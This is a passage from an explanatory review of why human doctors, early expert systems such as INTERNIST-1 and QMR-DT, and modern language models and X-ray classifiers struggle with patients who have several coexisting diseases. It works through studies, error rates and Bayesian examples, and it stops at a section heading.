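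All four language models did well on examination-style questions and worse in conversation. They often failed to ask for important parts of the history and had trouble combining details that came up at different points. Their accuracy also fell when the researchers removed the answer options. They did better when they read a summary of a conversation than in a live exchange, so they benefited from having someone else organise the facts. Sangwon and colleagues based their neurosurgery test on this method and found the steep drop described above.

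In a large British experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used people instead of simulated patients. They gave 1,298 adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

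| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had a language model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

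The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users had left out facts that the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

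Users then had to choose among the conditions the models suggested, an average of 2.21 per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were barely able to pick out the good suggestions, which limited the value of the differential.

The experiment did not have doctors interview the same people, so it does not prove that a doctor would have drawn out the missing facts. Bean and colleagues argue that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. As in most of the earlier studies, an answer earned credit if it named just one relevant condition.

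The researchers also repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the participants. The agents named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the human scores. This is a reason for caution about CRAFT-MD and the other simulated consultations, because real patients may be harder to interview.

### How clinicians go wrong

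Doctors can examine and question their patients and still misdiagnose many of them. *Possible, Probable, Sure, Wrong*, a commentary published by the US government health-research agency AHRQ, gives a typical estimate of 10% to 15% for the rate of diagnostic error in practice. A Swiss study, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, found that the emergency department and discharge diagnoses differed in 10.1% of 515 patients. Half of these discrepancies were missed or delayed diagnoses and half were wrong ones. Most of the patients (70%) had at least two chronic illnesses.

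*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), by Mark Graber and colleagues, is the best-known analysis of why doctors make these errors. They examined 100 errors involving internists, 90 of which had injured the patient, including 33 deaths. Organisational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the cases, and problems in the clinician's thinking to 74%. Doctors seldom lacked the necessary knowledge. The most common single cause was premature closure. The cases came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so they do not show how often doctors make such errors. Reviewers who know how a case ended may also find the missed alternative more obvious than it was at the time.

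Premature closure makes clinicians less able to notice a finding that does not fit. Research cited by Marcin and colleagues found that physicians who had not thought of the correct diagnosis tried to explain away the evidence against their own diagnosis. Blaser, Schaye and colleagues call this habit of making the data fit a favoured explanation "Crabtree's bludgeon" in *Hickam's dictum, Occam's razor, and Crabtree's bludgeon*. A doctor who has settled on pneumonia might decide that the woman's ankles are swollen because she sits all day.

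Anchoring can begin before the doctor meets the patient. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied people with known heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath (108,019 patients, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM). The reason for the visit recorded on arrival mentioned heart failure for some patients but not others. RT Magazine's *Bias May Affect Testing for Pulmonary Embolism* reports that doctors were a third less likely to test for a lung clot when the note mentioned heart failure. Yet both groups had the same rate of lung clots over the next 30 days. If heart failure had really made a clot less likely in the first group, that group should have had fewer.

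This is strong but not conclusive evidence that a few words can narrow a doctor's search. JournalFeed's *Anchoring* points out that staff probably did not mention heart failure at random. The share of patients previously admitted for worsening heart failure also differed between the two groups (25.5% and 43.6%). Some of the tests the researchers counted are also used for purposes other than finding clots.

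The study also suggests that knowing a patient's baseline can help or harm diagnosis. A history of heart failure is relevant to a new episode of breathlessness, but knowing about it becomes harmful when the doctor assumes heart failure is the cause. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* makes a similar point about starting points in general, noting that accurate figures on how common a disease is can usefully guide clinicians.

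Radiologists call their version of the problem satisfaction of search. After finding one abnormality on an image, they become more likely to miss another. On this woman's chest X-ray, a radiologist might report an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs but overlook a small patch of pneumonia. The reported findings would be correct, but her doctors might take the report as evidence that she had no infection.

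### One disease or several?

Whether to keep looking after finding one plausible disease depends partly on how likely a second one is. Occam's razor favours a single cause, while Hickam's dictum, named after the American physician John Hickam, holds that "a man can have as many diseases as he damn well pleases".

Some invented numbers show when one diagnosis is more likely than two. Suppose two unrelated acute illnesses each affect one person in 1,000 in a given month. About one person in a million will have both by chance. A rare disease that affects one person in 100,000 and explains the same findings is ten times as likely, so Occam's razor leads to the right choice. But if one of the acute illnesses is instead a chronic condition that one older person in eight already has, roughly the figure for COPD in the US survey, the combination occurs in one older person in 8,000. That makes it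 more than 12 times as likely as the rare disease.

The patient with lung cancer had one disease that doctors took for two. *Not Everything Has a Single Diagnosis* describes the reverse, a patient whose chest pain, breathing trouble and vomiting of blood looked like a ruptured gullet but who had a collapsed lung, an inflamed pancreas and bleeding in the upper gut.

Aberegg and colleagues, whose review of 220 published case records found only unifying diagnoses, also searched the medical literature for discussions of Hickam's dictum and sorted the examples. As MDedge describes it, they found four ways in which a patient can have more than one diagnosis:

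- Doctors discover a condition by accident that is causing no symptoms.
- The patient already had a known condition before the new illness.
- One disease causes another, or the two are otherwise causally linked.
- The patient has two unrelated diseases, and both cause symptoms.

Known pre-existing conditions made up almost a third of the examples, and 40% of the multiple diagnoses had a causal link. Newswise reports that independent diseases that both caused symptoms were rare. The woman's diagnoses fit this pattern, since her COPD is a known pre-existing condition and her pneumonia may have triggered her heart failure. The pattern suggests that a doctor who finds one disease should look for its usual causes and complications, which is consistent with Occam's razor.

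The evidence comes from published articles, though, and doctors tend to write up unusual cases. Studies of everyday practice suggest that conditions may coexist by chance more often. *Comorbidity in primary care*, which followed patients of family doctors over time, concluded that most associations between common conditions are not causal. In *Disease diagnosis in primary care in Uganda*, 35% of the outpatient visits with a diagnosis had more than one, and 48% of malaria diagnoses were made alongside another. Some recorded diagnoses, such as "cough or cold", are little more than symptoms, so these figures probably overstate how many patients had two separate diseases. But children with both malaria and a chest infection are common in some clinics, whether or not the two are linked.

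Doctors who underestimate how often unrelated diseases occur together may leave the second disease untreated. MDedge cites research in which older patients with a known chronic illness were 30% to 60% less likely to receive treatment for an unrelated condition than similar patients without the chronic illness.

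## Why does a second disease upset systems that treat diagnoses as rivals?

Many early diagnostic programs could not add a second disease to the first, as a doctor can after noticing it, because their designers assumed that each patient has only one disease. Under that assumption, all evidence for heart failure is also evidence against pneumonia. The designers assumed this because allowing for every combination of diseases makes the calculation enormous. INTERNIST-1 and its successors were designed to get around this problem, and they partly succeeded.

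### Bayes' theorem with one disease per patient

In *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, Ledley and Lusted (1959) proposed diagnosing disease with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For each disease, the method multiplies the base rate (how common the disease is among similar patients) by the probability that someone with the disease would have the findings. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the probability of each disease.

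The best-known early program of this kind came from a surgical unit in Leeds. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) compared its diagnoses with the doctors' for 304 patients with sudden abdominal pain. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) later studied the system in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Doctors' initial diagnoses were correct in 45.6% of cases before the system arrived and 65.3% while they had it. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, some of the gain may have come from the systematic questioning the computer required.

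The one-disease assumption probably did little harm in Leeds, because sudden abdominal pain usually has one main cause, such as appendicitis or a perforated ulcer. Hasman notes in a commentary on the trial that the team chose this problem deliberately. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) give another example, Pathfinder, a program that diagnoses lymph node diseases. Two such diseases rarely occupy the same part of the same node, so the program can safely treat them as rivals. They point out that the assumption fails in general internal medicine, where patients often have several diseases.

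Treating diagnoses as rivals fails for a 74-year-old woman with both heart failure and pneumonia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of patients like her have heart failure and 10% have pneumonia. A raised blood marker of heart strain occurs in 90% of people with heart failure and 10% of people without it. Fever occurs in 80% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it. She has both findings.

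If she can have at most one disease, there are three possibilities. If she can have both, and the two diseases occur independently, there are four. Each product in the table is the base rate of that possibility times the probability of the marker times the probability of the fever. The number after each product is its share of the column's total.

| What she has | At most one disease | Both diseases allowed |
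| --- | --- | --- |
| Heart failure only | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0180 (0.55) | 0.18 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0162 (0.37) |
| Pneumonia only | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0080 (0.24) | 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0064 (0.14) |
| Both | Not possible | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0144 (0.33) |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0070 (0.21) | 0.72 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0072 (0.16) |

The one-disease method gives pneumonia a probability of 0.24. If the patient can have both diseases at once, the probability is 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47, almost twice as high.

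The two methods give different probabilities for pneumonia only because of the heart marker. If fever were the only finding, both would put pneumonia at 0.47. The method that allows both diseases keeps that figure when the marker is added, because the marker is unrelated to pneumonia. The one-disease method lowers it to 0.24, because the marker makes heart failure more likely and the probabilities of rival diseases cannot total more than 1. If an ultrasound then proved heart failure, the one-disease method would put pneumonia at zero, even though heart failure does not explain the fever.

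A program that allows combinations of diseases must still choose what to report. The most likely entry in the right-hand column is heart failure alone, at 0.37, slightly ahead of both diseases together at 0.33. A program that displayed only that entry would omit pneumonia, even though she has an almost even chance of having it.

### When one finding has two possible causes

The marker and the fever are easy to handle because each points to one of the two diseases. Both diseases can cause breathlessness, so a program needs a rule for what happens when a patient has both. The usual choice is the noisy-OR model, in which each disease present has an independent chance of causing the finding, and the finding is absent only if none of them causes it. A small extra probability, called the "leak", covers all causes outside the model.

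Suppose heart failure causes breathlessness with probability 0.8, pneumonia with probability 0.7, and anything else with probability 0.05. In a patient with both diseases, the probability that none of the three causes breathlessness is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.06, so the patient is breathless with probability 0.94. That probability is 0.81 with heart failure alone, about 0.72 with pneumonia alone, and 0.05 with neither.

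If breathlessness is the only finding, it raises the probability of pneumonia from its base rate of 0.10 to 0.29. If a test then confirms heart failure, the probability of pneumonia drops to 0.11. This effect is called explaining away, because confirming one cause of a finding makes the finding weaker evidence for the other causes. The drop is correct, since heart failure accounts for the breathlessness. If the test had instead ruled out heart failure, the probability of pneumonia would have risen to 0.61.

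Confirming heart failure therefore lowers the probability of pneumonia in both models, almost to its base rate in the noisy-OR model and to zero under the one-disease assumption. The difference matters most when there is separate evidence for pneumonia. If the woman has all three findings (breathlessness, the heart marker and fever), the noisy-OR model puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.57. Confirming heart failure lowers it only to 0.51, because heart failure does not explain the fever. At that probability, a doctor would still have good reason to order a chest X-ray.

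The noisy-OR model also reduces the number of probabilities that experts have to supply. For a finding with ten possible causes, a complete description needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes, while the noisy-OR model needs only ten probabilities plus the leak.

### Why the number of combinations explodes

Each disease can be present or absent, so n diseases give 2^n combinations. Ten diseases give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. To find the probability that a patient has pneumonia, a program has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations that include pneumonia, which is half of them, and divide the sum by the total for all combinations.

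Shwe and colleagues calculated how long it would take to consider every combination of the 534 adult diseases in the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base. A hypothetical machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second, more than 30 times as fast as a leading supercomputer of the time, would need more than 10^144 years to diagnose one patient. Assuming that the patient has only one disease reduces the 2^534 combinations to 534 single diseases, which a desktop computer of the period could score in seconds.

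Another approach, set covering, looks only for the smallest group of diseases that explains all the findings. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Candidates and Symptom Clusterings for Multidisorder Diagnosis* describes set covering and an algorithm that made it much faster on the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base. In the woman's case, heart failure and pneumonia together explain the breathlessness, swollen ankles and fever, but an infection of a heart valve can cause all three on its own. Without probabilities, set covering follows Occam's razor and would choose the single disease, however rare it is, so it goes wrong in the same cases as the razor.

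### How INTERNIST-1 found diseases one at a time

The INTERNIST-1 team met this problem in its first year, when the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built a program that searched for a single explanation by following chains of cause and effect. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that the program's running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If a patient had two independent diseases, or even one irrelevant finding, the search never reached an answer. The team replaced this version with one that looked for one disease at a time.

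The new program used a profile of each disease that listed its findings and gave each one two scores. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease have the finding. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by heavy drinking, fever has a frequency of 4 and an evoking strength of 0. Most patients with the disease have a fever, but fever is too common in other illnesses to suggest this one. Each finding also had an import score, from 1 to 5, which was the same for every disease and measured how necessary it was to explain the finding.

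Clinicians who had reviewed the literature set these scores by judgement, because published figures were rare. By 1982, after 15 person-years of work, the knowledge base covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

A user entered the findings that were present and those that were absent, and the program then scored every disease that could explain at least one of them. A disease gained points for each finding it explained. It lost points for each expected finding that was absent, and for each finding it left unexplained:

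| Score level | Finding explained (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding unexplained (importance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose the woman has only three findings, breathlessness, swollen ankles and fever, each with an importance of 3. Breathlessness has an evoking strength of 2 for all the diseases, swollen ankles have 3 for heart failure, and fever has 2 for pneumonia. These levels are invented, and the example ignores absent findings.

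| Disease | Breathlessness | Swollen ankles | Fever | Total | Left unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart failure | +10 | +20 | −10 | 20 | Fever |
| Pneumonia | +10 | −10 | +10 | 10 | Ankles |
| COPD flare-up | +10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | Ankles, fever |

The program next identified the diseases competing with the leader. According to Miller and colleagues, it treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more findings than one of them did alone. In this case, a COPD flare-up explains nothing that heart failure doesn't, so the two compete. Pneumonia adds an explanation for the fever, so it does not compete with heart failure, and the program could accept both. This rule let INTERNIST-1 diagnose several diseases without examining every combination.

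If the leader had no competitors, or was at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one, the program concluded that the patient had it. It set the threshold at 90 because this is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Otherwise it asked questions, and the kind of question depended on how close the race was:

- If the nearest competitor was 46 to 89 points behind, the program looked for findings specific to the leader.
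- If two to four diseases were within 45 points of each other, it asked the questions that would best separate them.
- If there were five or more, it asked about findings that they usually cause, expecting some negative answers to eliminate candidates.

The system asked about history first, then the physical examination, then laboratory tests, starting with the cheaper and safer ones. If it ran out of useful questions, it listed the competing diseases as unresolved.

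After reaching a diagnosis, the program removed every finding that the disease could explain and started again with the rest. It gave bonus points to diseases that its knowledge base linked to the one it had just diagnosed, such as known complications. It stopped when only unimportant findings were left. For the woman, a diagnosis of heart failure would remove the breathlessness and the swollen ankles. The fever, with an importance of 3, would remain, so the program would look for its cause.

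Miller and colleagues show the program's run on a published case of a woman over 55 with about 50 positive findings. The program first separated chronic active hepatitis, a liver inflammation, from a rival liver disease. Links from hepatitis then helped it conclude that she also had fluid in the abdomen and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. The researchers stopped the run there because it had covered the main diagnoses. If they had let it continue, it would have tried to explain her arthritis and the inflamed lining of her lungs.

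### Where the shortcut fails

Removing explained findings is a reasonable approximation to explaining away when the first disease nearly always causes them. In the noisy-OR example, once heart failure was confirmed, breathlessness raised the probability of pneumonia only from its base rate of 0.10 to 0.11, so ignoring the breathlessness would have changed little.

INTERNIST-1 removed the findings on a disease's profile once it concluded that disease, which is a poor approximation when the disease seldom causes those findings. The profile of alcoholic hepatitis lists mild swelling of both legs with a frequency of only 2, which Shwe and colleagues later translated into a probability of 0.20. Suppose a patient with alcoholic hepatitis has swollen legs, and that heart failure has a base rate of 0.2 and causes such swelling half the time. Ignoring other causes, the noisy-OR model raises the probability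 of heart failure from 0.20 to 0.43. INTERNIST-1 would have removed the swelling as soon as it concluded hepatitis. It would also have removed a fever, which is on the same profile, and might then have missed pneumonia.

The rule for competitors still assumes that a patient has only one disease from each group of competitors. In the woman's case, a lung clot that explained only her breathlessness would count as a competitor of heart failure. Once the program had concluded heart failure, no findings would be left to suggest the clot, although a patient can have both. INTERNIST-1 could find a second disease only if that disease explained something the first did not. Doctors also have the most difficulty with patients whose diseases share most of their findings, so the program was weakest on the cases where doctors most needed help.

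### The 1982 test

The 19 published cases in Miller and colleagues' test suited the question because they contained 43 confirmed major diagnoses, an average of more than two per patient. The team compared the program with the doctors who had treated the patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and the experts who had discussed the cases at the hospital's conferences. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was definite or came first on an unresolved list.

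| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating clinicians | Case discussants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), the treating clinicians found 28 (65%) and the discussants 35 (81%). The program made slightly fewer wrong diagnoses than either group, and it found seven diagnoses that the clinicians or the discussant had missed. The study is better evidence on coexisting diseases than most later studies because it counted every major disease, not just one per patient. But Miller and colleagues added up diagnoses across all the patients, so the totals do not show how often the program found all of a patient's diseases.

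The test also made the program look better than it would have been in practice, because the researchers reviewed 42 cases and kept only those whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. The knowledge base covered an estimated 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. They calculated that if the program covers 75% of diseases, it will cover all three diseases of a patient who has three only 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Gaps in a knowledge base therefore matter more as the number of diseases per patient rises.

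Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most frequent fault, in six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case, it attributed a patient's low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have searched for a separate cause of the low potassium. The error occurred because the profiles mixed the causes of a disease with its effects.

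The researchers also listed these weaknesses:

- The program could not withdraw a diagnosis, even when later answers contradicted it.
- It worked on one group of competing diseases at a time and could not survey a complicated patient as a whole.
- It counted related findings twice. Bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in liver disease, usually appears in the urine when its level in the blood is high, yet both results added points. This favoured the most common explanation.
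- It had no sense of anatomy. In one case it could not tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient who had an inflamed pancreas.
- It could not represent the order in which findings appeared, and often not their severity.

A program that cannot withdraw a diagnosis is especially harmful when a patient has several diseases. If the first diagnosis is wrong, the program has already removed findings that belong to the true disease, and it bases every later step on the findings that remain. By contrast, a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia too early can still reconsider when the antibiotics fail.

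### QMR gives the work back to the doctor

Pople later designed a successor, CADUCEUS, that would reason about causes, timing and severity, but it needed a much more detailed knowledge base. According to Miller, Myers said that he had already given ten years to the first knowledge base and did not have another hundred to give.

Miller and Myers instead moved the existing knowledge base to the personal computer as Quick Medical Reference (QMR). An INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time, and Miller thought few doctors needed a machine to take over a whole case. QMR answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes, such as which findings would help confirm a suspected disease, or which complications to look for in a patient with diabetes.

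One QMR function looked for small groups of related diseases that together fitted a few findings. When a user entered fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia, it returned 135 ranked possibilities. A single disease, an infection of the heart valves, ranked first, but the list also included combinations, such as rheumatoid arthritis with two of its complications. The doctor still had to judge which of the 135 were worth pursuing.

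### QMR-DT replaces the scores with probabilities

Shwe and colleagues tried to give the same knowledge a sounder basis in probability. Their program, QMR-DT, covered 534 diseases and 4,040 findings, with 40,740 links between them. They translated the five frequency levels into probabilities of 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985, and estimated base rates from the records of about 192,000 patients discharged from US hospitals in 1984. They derived the leak for each finding partly from its importance score. A rapid heartbeat had the largest leak, at 0.153, because it often has no serious cause.

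QMR-DT allowed a patient to have any number of diseases and combined their effects with the noisy-OR model. Shwe and colleagues made several other simplifying assumptions to keep the model manageable, and gave examples of where each fails.

They assumed that diseases occur independently. This is reasonable for a heart attack and an overactive parathyroid gland, but wrong for heart failure and a narrowed aortic valve, because the narrowed valve strains the heart. The woman's diseases are also linked. If heart failure doubles the risk of pneumonia, and the overall base rates in the earlier calculation stay the same, her probability of pneumonia given the marker and the fever rises from 0.47 to 0.57, and her probability of having both diseases rises from 0.33 to 0.46. Assuming independence is a much smaller error than assuming that a patient has only one disease, but both errors make the second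 disease look less likely than it is.

They also assumed that findings are independent of each other once the patient's diseases are known. This is false for muscle weakness and constipation in a patient with an overactive parathyroid gland. High blood calcium causes both, so a patient with one is more likely to have the other. The noisy-OR model has a similar problem when two diseases cause a finding by the same route. An overactive parathyroid gland and myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, both weaken the muscles by raising calcium, so the model is wrong to treat their effects as separate.

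The program also simplified its description of a patient. It recorded each disease as present or absent, without distinguishing mild from severe cases. It also treated all findings as effects of disease, so a history of smoking appeared as a consequence of a heart attack.

### The cost of an exact answer

Even with these assumptions, the program had 2^534 combinations of diseases to consider. David Heckerman, a member of the team, had found an exact shortcut that treats positive and negative findings differently. If a finding is absent, none of its possible causes produced it, so the program can lower the probability of each one separately. If a finding is present, the program must consider its possible causes together, because confirming one makes the others less likely. The running time therefore grows exponentially only with the number of positive findings.

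This helped with small cases. With about nine findings, the exact method took around a minute on a Macintosh of the time. The cases the team later used for testing had an average of 18 positive findings and a maximum of 31. If each additional positive finding doubled the time, a case with 18 would take more than eight hours, and one with 31 about eight years.

The team therefore used simulation. The program generated 40,000 imaginary patients, each with a random set of diseases, and weighted each one by how well those diseases accounted for the real patient's findings. The estimated probability of pneumonia was the weighted share of imaginary patients who had it. To avoid wasting effort on unlikely diseases, the program started with about 20 candidates found by a method much like INTERNIST-1's, choosing diseases and removing the findings they explained. The starting point affected only how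 quickly the simulation reached an answer, because any starting point would have led to the same answer with enough trials.

### A test without multiple diseases

In the second part of their study, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) compared QMR-DT with QMR and with a version of Bayes' theorem that allowed only one disease. They used teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, a medical education service. The knowledge bases covered 41 cases, but the researchers excluded the three with more than one disease because those were difficult to analyse properly. They used 15 of the others for development and tested the programs on the remaining 23.

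| | QMR | Bayes, one disease only | QMR-DT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| In the top 5 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| In the top 20 | 22 | 23 | 20 |
| Time per case | 5 to 20 seconds | 3 seconds on average | 94 minutes on average |

QMR-DT's rankings did not differ from those of any of the others by a statistically significant amount. The team had shown that it could turn the Pittsburgh scores into a formal probability model without a clear loss of accuracy. But because each test patient had only one disease, allowing for several could not improve the rankings and could easily worsen them. In a case of thyroid cancer, the one-disease method ranked the correct diagnosis second and QMR-DT ranked it 57th. The test did not measure whether QMR-DT was better at diagnosing patients with several diseases, which was the reason for its extra computation.

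Middleton and colleagues also ran the program on published hospital cases with many findings and several coexisting diseases. In many of these cases, two runs on the same patient gave noticeably different probabilities, so 40,000 trials were not enough. An improved simulation method later gave repeatable results on complex cases. Repeatable results can still be wrong, and the team planned to measure accuracy on patients with several diseases in a later study.

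In one early failure, a small data error led QMR-DT to give a man no chance of having primary aldosteronism, the hormone disorder he actually had. The hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with the disease, all of them women, so the program had set the base rate for men to zero. Bayes' theorem multiplies the base rate by the evidence, so no evidence could raise his probability above zero. The team corrected the base rate by hand.

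### Why the approach did not spread

Speed was probably not the decisive obstacle, though it was the most obvious one. Middleton and colleagues expected a 64-processor computer to cut the 94 minutes to about a minute and a half, and ordinary computers have since become far faster than that.

Gathering medical knowledge was a more lasting problem. Miller estimates that the INTERNIST-1 and QMR knowledge base took about 50 person-years to build and maintain. A contributor usually spent two to four weeks on one disease and read 50 to 250 articles. To correct QMR-DT's assumptions, the team would also have had to add links between diseases, degrees of severity and the intermediate steps by which diseases cause findings, each with its own probabilities. CADUCEUS had already stalled for lack of such knowledge, partly because few published studies recorded how severe an illness was or how it developed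 over time.

Doctors also had to enter the findings themselves, in the program's own vocabulary, and QMR-DT had not been shown to help them. QMR reached the market in the 1990s, but Miller believes that sales faltered because buyers received too little training to keep using it. The commercial version is no longer sold. In a 2016 textbook chapter, Miller mentions a non-commercial successor in development at Vanderbilt University. DXplain, from the same era, survived, and in 2025 it performed about as well as two language models.

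These obstacles are not flaws in the idea of calculating with combinations of diseases, and researchers have recently begun to pair probability models with language models. In the meantime, most developers turned to a cheaper source of medical knowledge than experts reading articles, using the records and images that hospitals were already storing.

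## Why do systems trained on patient records and images falter when conditions coexist?

Systems trained on patient records and images learn from past cases instead of expert-written disease profiles. Each case is labelled with a diagnosis, and the program can learn only the distinctions in those labels. Some labels record one disease in a patient who had two, and others leave out a disease that nobody had asked about. Researchers often miss the resulting errors because they test the program on cases labelled in the same way.

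### One label per patient

In *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification*, Bahram, Omer and Mohammed (2026) compared seven programs that sort chest X-rays into five classes: pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19, an enlarged heart, and normal. Each program classified more than 90% of the 3,517 test films correctly, and the best reached 92.3%.

The pneumonia, enlarged-heart and normal films came from a large US collection in which one film can have several labels. Bahram and colleagues kept only the films with a single label, so that each had one right answer. Their programs were neither trained nor tested on a film like that of the 74-year-old woman with heart failure and pneumonia. Any single class they chose for her would leave out at least one of her conditions. In the early Bayesian programs, the one-disease assumption was a rule in the calculation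 that a programmer could change, but here it is also built into the training and test films.

The single-label format probably reduces clinical applicability for older hospital patients, because chest findings so often occur together, although Bahram and colleagues present it as an improvement. In CheXpert, a public collection with 223,414 training films, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) appeared on 64% of the films that showed consolidation, the dense patch typical of pneumonia (*C2A*, 2026). Fluid around the lung appeared on 51% of the films that showed fluid in the lung tissue. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. Even so, a study that dropped every CheXpert film with more than one finding would lose most of its films with consolidation.

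Labels can also omit a second condition unintentionally. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review a collection of limb X-rays that were originally labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The original labels had marked 92% of the films with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with worn joints. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant.

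A program trained on those labels therefore receives many films of worn joints labelled normal. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.76 for worn joints and 0.91 for all abnormal films. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, as it did for the blood tests. Missing a worn joint seldom harms anyone, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge, but it would matter more if a radiologist looking for pneumonia did not mention a slightly enlarged heart.

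### A separate answer for each disease

Many chest X-ray systems avoid the forced choice by giving a separate probability for each finding. Such a system could give the woman a 0.8 probability of pneumonia and a 0.7 probability of fluid in the lungs, because the two do not have to add up to 1.

A separate probability for each finding still does not show how likely the findings are to occur together. *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) points out that standard systems treat findings as independent of each other once they have processed the image. Suppose a hazy area on an X-ray has a 45% chance of being fluid alone, 45% infection alone, 5% both and 5% neither. The system would correctly report 50% for fluid and 50% for infection. But it would report the same figures for a patient with a 25% chance of each of the four possibilities. The first patient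 almost certainly needs treatment, while the second has a one in four chance of having neither condition.

A larger practical problem is that one disease can look like another. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) describes a study in which the Danish radiologist Louis Plesner and his team tested four commercial tools on 2,040 consecutive adult chest X-rays from four hospitals. The patients' median age was 72. The tools looked for airspace disease (a pattern that pneumonia or fluid in the lung can cause), a collapsed lung, and fluid around the lung. The team compared the tools' findings with the reports that 72 radiologists had written.

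The tools missed about as many findings as the radiologists but raised more false alarms, especially on films that showed several findings at once. The table shows how specificity ranged across the tools. Specificity is the share of films without a given finding that a tool correctly identified as not having it.

| Finding the tool looked for | Films with no more than one finding | Films with four or more findings |
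| --- | --- | --- |
| Airspace disease | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Collapsed lung | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Fluid around the lung | 95–100% | 65–92% |

The four tools wrongly reported airspace disease on 31% to 73% of chest X-rays that showed many other findings but no airspace disease. All four mistook lung scarring in a 71-year-old man for airspace disease. Overall, only 40% to 50% of their airspace disease alerts were correct. The tools already gave a separate answer for each finding, so being forced to choose a single answer cannot explain these errors.

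The number of findings may not fully explain the lower specificity. Specificity was also lower on films taken from front to back, which is how hospitals usually X-ray patients who are too ill to stand. Such patients probably have more diseases as well as poorer films. In their everyday work, the radiologists also had the patient's history and earlier images, which the tools lacked.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a more recent study, found a similar imbalance when it compared a system with two radiologists on 500 films, using a senior radiologist's reading as the standard. The system detected 96.9% of the findings, against 80.6% and 82.9% for the radiologists, but its specificity was 63.9%, against 93.2% and 95.5%. A manufacturer could reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but the system would then miss more findings.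 The study did not break the results down by the number of findings per film, so it cannot confirm that films with several findings caused the false alarms.

### Diseases that are not on the list

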